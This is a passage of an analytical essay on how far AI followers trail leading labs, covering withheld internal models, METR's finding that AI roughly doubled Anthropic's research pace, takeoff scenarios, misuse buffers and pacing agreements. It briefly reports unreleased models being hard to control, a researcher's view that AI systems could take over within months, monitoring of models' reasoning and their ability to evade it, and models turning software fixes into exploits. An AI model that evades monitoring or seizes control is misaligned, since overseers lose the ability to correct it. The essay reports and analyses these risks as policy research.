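The lags reported so far are all between released models. If OpenAI and Anthropic have much better models than the ones they sell, their followers are further behind than those lags suggest. If the laboratories use those better models to speed up their research, the gap may also be growing.

### Models the public can't use

The dates are clearest for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers were using it by March 2026, when the company polled 130 of them about how much it helped, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. A limited group of outsiders got access on 7 April. The public got a model of about the same strength on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic therefore had this level of capability at least 70 days before the public did, or 100 days if its researchers had Mythos Preview from the start of March.

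Even under restricted release, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software in the first weeks of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's restraint had a limited effect on the spread of such skills, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in hacking ability that same April.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said the models were hard to control in tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The sources were anonymous, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. But some of the models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann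 hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems.

We can write down how withholding affects a measured lag. Let h be the time a leader keeps a level of capability to itself before releasing it, and f the time a follower does the same. Then

true lag = public lag + h − f

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when it went on sale. If, for illustration, Anthropic had kept Claude Fable 5.1 internal for 70 days before release and Moonshot had kept Kimi internal for 30, the true lag would have been 92 days. A follower's model loses value quickly as the leaders improve theirs, so followers probably release sooner after finishing a model than leaders do. Public comparisons therefore probably make followers look closer than they are.

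The distortion would be much worse if the leaders stopped releasing their best models, as some people at both companies have discussed. Moonshot would catch up with the best public model within months and then pass it. Every public index would then rank a Chinese company first, even if it had actually fallen further behind.

A developer also can't distil a model it can't query. One published proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't replace the large sets of answers that followers have bought from public models. Followers could still steal the model's weights, or learn from it indirectly if the laboratory had trained a public model on the withheld model's answers.

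Leading companies need revenue to pay for their computing, and withholding models reduces it. Mills describes a compromise that some people favour, in which the companies keep their best models in-house and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold models back even when doing so was costly, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

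### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including those for unreleased models. However, METR could not freely use those models or Anthropic's systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

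METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

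Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier figures for Anthropic might have been too low, which would exaggerate the change. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

People outside the company would have struggled to notice any of this. On Epoch AI's index, the best public score has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise steady pace. The internal models' scores rule out that reading.

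METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. Progress has sped up this much before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the current acceleration to AI.

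Anthropic also redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to read it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

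The redactions are also evidence about diffusion. Luke Sernau assumed in 2023 that Google's competitors knew whatever Google knew, but Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things its competitors don't, and that they would move faster if they found out.

### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic's own figures are more dramatic but weaker as evidence. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In the March poll, the median researcher reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had been unimpressed by an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly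 because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up.

Some of Anthropic's tests don't rely on anyone's impressions. In one that asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another test, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable, using about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

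Thomas Kwa of METR argues that eight times as much code implies a much smaller speed-up in research, because the rest of a researcher's work becomes the bottleneck. (Others at METR disagree.) Suppose an engineer used to spend half the week coding and the other half deciding what to test and making sense of the results. If coding becomes eight times faster, the same work takes 1/2 + 1/16 of a week, so the engineer is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the engineer would be only twice as fast. Much of the extra code must then be code that wasn't worth writing before.

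Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research progress appeared in the last section, gave an even lower figure. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's central estimate is well above that, though the low end of its range isn't.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's result implies about researchers. (Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment.) A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so for effective compute to grow twice as fast while training compute grows at its old rate, efficiency must grow more than twice as fast. At the growth rates used earlier, fourfold a year for compute and sixfold for efficiency, the two contribute 1.39 and 1.79 in natural logarithms, for a total of 3.18. To double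 the total to 6.36 while compute still adds 1.39, efficiency has to contribute 4.97, about 2.8 times as much as before.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so 2.8 times the progress takes about eight times the labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times, because a laboratory that works faster also runs out of easy ideas faster. That would be equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work each day.

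Kwa's argument and Cotra's can't both be right unless something other than AI explains much of the acceleration. If AI has sped up little besides coding, nobody is working ten times as fast, and part of the rise in scores must have another cause, perhaps models that happen to suit the benchmarks. If AI has doubled the pace, it must be helping a great deal with choosing and interpreting experiments, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Anthropic selected 129 moments when a researcher was about to make a poor choice and asked Claude for a next step instead. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time, but the selection favored the model. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

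### How the gap could grow with no change in computing

Suppose a leader always has ten times as much computing power as a follower. If both have the same number of human researchers, Greenblatt's formula implies that the follower progresses at about 35% of the leader's speed. But if AI does all the research, the follower's speed drops to 10% of the leader's, because a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many AI researchers. The follower can then no longer make up for a shortage of chips by hiring more people.

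That is the extreme case, and laboratories haven't reached it. It also assumes that both sides have equally good AI researchers, but a leader can use its best model for research before anyone else has access to it.

If only the leader has sped up, a follower's lag should eventually grow. Suppose the lag is four months when the leader doubles its pace. The lag stays the same for the next four months, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached at the old pace. It then grows by half a month every month, reaching eight months a year after the acceleration.

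Anthropic's acceleration began around October 2025. On this reasoning, a follower that was four months behind then should have been eight months behind by October 2026, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when it went on sale that month. Either the followers have sped up too, or much of the leaders' extra progress is in models they haven't released.

The followers have had the chance to speed up their research with AI. A Moonshot engineer can code with open models, or rent an American one where its maker allows it. But outsiders can't use the withheld models, and a follower has fewer chips to run AI agents on. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that AI companies use their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than ordinary users. That number is rough, and Moonshot isn't an ordinary user, but the gap in compute is probably large.

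Methods also leak. A researcher who moves to a competitor can describe an idea that Claude found as easily as one that a colleague found. If that happens quickly, the follower gets most of the benefit of the leader's faster research without speeding up its own. But the researcher can't bring along the in-house model or the computers it runs on, so the follower depends on a steady supply of leaks and falls behind whenever the leader keeps a method secret for longer.

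There are signs of some openness. OpenAI published its pretraining loss over time in November, and Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's, noting that laboratories rarely share such data. But the curves were meant to help companies agree on limits to the pace of development. They show competitors how good the models were after pretraining, but not how the companies made them.

The need for experiments is a better reason to doubt that AI will speed up research without limit. Claude can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but running it still takes as much computing as before. In Greenblatt's formula, ten times the labour with the same computing gives only 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times the progress. Anthropic lists chips and electricity among what could stall progress. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year,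 though readers can't check this because of the redactions. In the few-projects picture, a shortage of computing still favours the leaders, because it slows the developers with the fewest chips most.

### What more disclosure could settle

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read and which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible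 that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The public learned of the difference only because Anthropic had given METR access. Evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* puts it. Indirect signs, such as revenue, can mislead. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration happened because Anthropic, already growing about tenfold a year, had become a larger part of the total.

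Laboratories could easily correct the bias from withheld models by publishing, after a delay if necessary, the date their staff first used each model. Anyone could then add the time each model was withheld to the public lag.

To find out whether the leading laboratories are extending their lead, we would need scores for several laboratories' internal models on the same tests, and the tests would have to be hard enough that the best models didn't score near the maximum. Pretraining loss wouldn't be enough, since it doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning.

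To show that AI is the cause, we would need information about how the research is done. Anthropic has published a first snapshot of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates its computing. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway. Even complete figures from Anthropic would describe only one leader. To know whether AI-assisted research favours the leaders, we would also need to know how much it has sped up research at Moonshot and DeepSeek.

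## What a lead of a few months is worth

Even if the laboratories published all of those measurements and everyone agreed that the best followers were four months behind, people would still argue about the few-projects picture, because the lead matters to them for different reasons. A browser maker wants time to fix its software. A government may fear that the first laboratory to automate its research will gain a lead that no one can close. Some of the leaders now want to slow down together, which is hard if others soon overtake them.

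### Time to prepare for misuse

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the gap between the best models and the widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During that time, defenders know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI, and can prepare for it. In Pilz, Heim and Brown's model of falling training costs, the developers that invest the most are the first to encounter dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues therefore wanted those developers to test for dangerous capabilities and share the results, and governments to prepare for the capabilities to spread.

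Toner was answering a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and adding safeguards. She accepts that such measures can help for a while, but objects that they target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, which becomes cheaper to reach every year. She imagines the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. A policy aimed at the frontier is easier to enforce because it only has to cover the largest computing clusters at any given time.

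*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that controlling which systems exist gets harder as the number of developers grows. It recommends reducing the harm that a capability does at a given level of diffusion.

Firefox shows what a defender can do with early access. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to stronger models and to better techniques for directing them and filtering their results. So the head start was worth a lot to an organisation that already had engineers who could use it.

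But those fixes can also show attackers where the flaws were, because Firefox's source code is public and a correction can appear there before users receive the update. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built working attacks from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, had turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

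Outsiders first got Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the buffer for this capability lasted less than seven months. Zhipu extended it slightly by withholding GLM 5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. Nobody can now withdraw the capability, and further restrictions on Anthropic would not change that. Mozilla and other software makers can still shorten the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users, which helps no matter which model an attacker uses.

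Toner thinks the leaders' newest models can protect against older ones to some extent in some cases, and Mozilla's experience in April supports her. Some people think they always can, but a better model at Anthropic doesn't help a water company that can't install updates without shutting down its pumps. Defenders against a pathogen may need stockpiles of protective equipment, new vaccines and checks on who orders DNA, and a few months is very little time to arrange them.

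Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the release of open models that match the frontier, or by predicting a dangerous capability before any model fully has it, so that defenders can start earlier. When she wrote, OpenAI had already said that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner thought the buffer for that capability had begun. A good forecast can be worth more than the lead itself because the time it adds doesn't depend on how quickly followers catch up.

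Toner also concedes the strategy could fail. Someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or several new threats could arrive at once. Against misuse, then, influence over a few leading projects can give defenders a warning and early use of the best tools, if the leaders look for dangers and share what they find. It can't fulfill her opponents' hope of keeping a capability from everyone else for good.

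### A lead that nobody can close

Bostrom's argument about decisive strategic advantage depends on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research. In *Superintelligence*, he calls the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it the "takeoff". A system that can improve its own design speeds up the next improvement. If the takeoff is shorter than the leader's lead over the runner-up, the leader finishes before anyone else has started. It then has a system that can out-plan its rivals and could use it to stop them from catching up. If the takeoff lasts decades, many projects go through it together. If it lasts months or years, either could happen.

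A simple case shows why the pace matters. Suppose the leader is four months ahead, with capability measured in months of progress at the current pace. Suppose also that at some level of capability AI takes over most of the research, and any developer that reaches this level speeds up sixfold. The leader reaches it four months before the follower.

| Months after the leader reaches that level | Gap if nobody speeds up | Gap if each developer speeds up sixfold there |
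|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 12 | 4 | 24 |

In the last column, the follower still reaches every level four months after the leader. But by the fourth month, that lag amounts to two years of progress at the old pace, about the distance between OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and the models on sale now. Measuring the lag only in months would miss this increase in the capability gap.

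The sixfold figure is invented. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a twofold speed-up, which would make a four-month lead worth eight months of progress at the old pace. That is useful to a company selling software, but it is not a decisive advantage. The case also assumes the follower gets the same speed-up as the leader. A follower with fewer chips might get a smaller one, and the gap would keep growing. Or the follower might steal the leader's model and close most of the gap at once.

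Members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect much larger speed-ups soon. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Until METR's assessment appeared, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

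A sceptic can reply that progress has been slower than the group itself predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the passage from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of fitting into 2027. The two also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, which would cause further delay unless AI made up the difference.

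The November forecast answers this with newer evidence. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is already speeding up research as much as their scenario predicted for five months from now. But their calculation relies on METR's partly redacted assessment, and Thomas Kwa's point that faster coding speeds up research by much less still applies. Others have moved in the same direction, though not as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

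Even if the forecasters are right about 2027, the leader might not get through the takeoff alone. If the takeoff lasts 18 months, a follower four months behind enters it when the leader is less than a quarter of the way through. The follower might still be hopelessly outmatched, as in the last column of the table, but it would have very capable AI by then.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different doubt. They distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. A laboratory with far better models than anyone else still needs factories, money and cooperation to do much with them. A state that expects to lose the race also has options besides catching up, such as a cyberattack or missile strike on the leader's data centres. These arguments are strongest if the leader's advantage emerges slowly and publicly, and weaker if the leader keeps its best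 models in-house and rivals learn only afterwards how good those models are.

The laboratory might also lose control of what it had built. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems themselves could take over within six to twelve months. In that case the lead would not benefit the laboratory, but its decisions would matter enormously to everyone else.

The leverage claim is strongest if takeoff is fast enough that influence over one or two laboratories may settle the outcome, and it hardly matters how many people have last year's models. But that influence has to come before or during the acceleration, when outsiders can see least of what is happening. If progress stays near today's pace, a four-month lead is too short for any laboratory to reach a position that others can't challenge, and this version of the claim fails.

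### Agreements to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading AI laboratories signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", to ask the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

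Sam Altman gave a reason similar to Toner's, saying in a podcast that OpenAI might have to pace development to leave "enough time for society to harden" (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A slowdown by the leaders would postpone the next dangerous capability, but it would help less against capabilities they already have, because followers could keep working towards those.

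The first formal agreement came on 29 September, when President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page pact calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but it is voluntary. David Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

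The Accord covers every company that has held the record on Epoch AI's index, but not open-weight developers such as Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and Amazon. That coverage is reasonable if the danger comes from the newest models, though it is a poor way to keep hacking tools from spreading.

In November, Pachocki (2026) went further in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed comparing developers by perplexity, another form of pretraining loss. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for monitoring is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will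 be.

Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, so they score better on this per-token measure even when they predict the same text equally well, as Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover say a third party could probably deal with this by testing every company's models on the same text.

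Jared Kaplan objects that pretraining loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and this problem is harder to fix. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also worries that developers could make their loss look worse without weakening the model, or put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of misbehaviour. He would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

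Kaplan agrees with Pachocki that the laboratories should use shared measures for pacing. Both proposals need only a few companies to take part at first, but would do little if a dozen others were about to pass the limit.

### How long the leaders could hold back

If the leaders slow down, how soon does a follower reach them? Suppose the follower is L months behind, and write l and f for the leaders' and the follower's pace during the agreement, as fractions of the pace before it. The follower closes f − l months of the gap each month, so it draws level after

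T = L / (f − l)

months, or never if f is no greater than l. The table uses a typical lag of four months and, for harder tasks, one of ten.

| Leaders' pace | Follower's pace | Draws level from 4 months behind | Draws level from 10 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Unchanged | 4 months | 10 months |
| Stopped | Half | 8 months | 20 months |
| Half | Unchanged | 8 months | 20 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 16 months | 40 months |
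| Half | Half | Never | Never |

The more followers depend on the leaders, the more they slow down when the leaders do, and the longer an agreement among the leaders can last. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would too, partly because the American models available to them would be less capable. The lower rows are more realistic if Moonshot gets most of its progress from American models and methods, and the upper rows are more realistic if these mainly save it some computing.

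Unreleased models would add some time to the lead, since a follower would have to match the leaders' internal models and not just their public ones. Secret research would make the end of an agreement more abrupt. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies stop training better models but keep discovering better methods, they build up an "overhang" of unused progress. Someone could leak or steal the methods, or a company that broke the agreement could use them to catch up quickly with the old trend. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because even a temporary delay gives more time, but they would also like to restrict the research.

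Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose restricting research by limiting the computing it uses. They want AI companies to disclose how they divide their computing, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and to shift most of it from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They think a year is most likely not enough, and that governments should use it to set up something more durable.

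One candidate is the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which governments would monitor the world's large computing clusters. Developers would publish their algorithmic advances, on the theory that nobody could use them dangerously without a cluster big enough for the monitors to detect. On 5 December backslashN objected that this theory looks doubtful now that Anthropic has disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models took. Smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough for dangerous use, or might be already.

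The arithmetic supports the worry. At the chip speeds used earlier, about 7,900 H100s, roughly 0.05% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same result would need about 1,300 chips after one year and 220 after two. Publishing every advance would also give a secret project the recipe that otherwise takes billions of dollars of experiments to find.

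Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, as he guesses, and this year's new methods make compute about three times as effective, matching it still takes 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 takes more. Another commenter concluded, more moderately than backslashN, that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause can't last as long.

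Nesov is right about today's best models, but his reply holds for only a year or two if methods keep improving and remain public. Monitoring is more promising against a project that wants to race ahead. Running thousands of AI researchers and testing their ideas takes far more computing than one training run, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. Toner similarly calls export controls useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the largest clusters. Monitoring computing could therefore support an agreement on the pace of frontier development even after it could no longer contain any particular capability.

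A lasting agreement would have to include China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" and proposes coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls that slow Chinese companies down. These aims conflict, since China has less reason to join an agreement that preserves an American lead. But the controls also make the leading developers less afraid of being overtaken if they slow down, and give Washington something to offer China.

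The leverage claim holds for slowing the frontier, but only for a limited period. A handful of American companies could slow it on their own for between four months and a year or two, depending on how much their followers rely on them. They could use that time to work on monitoring, or to bring China and the other developers into the agreement. To slow the frontier for longer, they would need the followers to slow down too.
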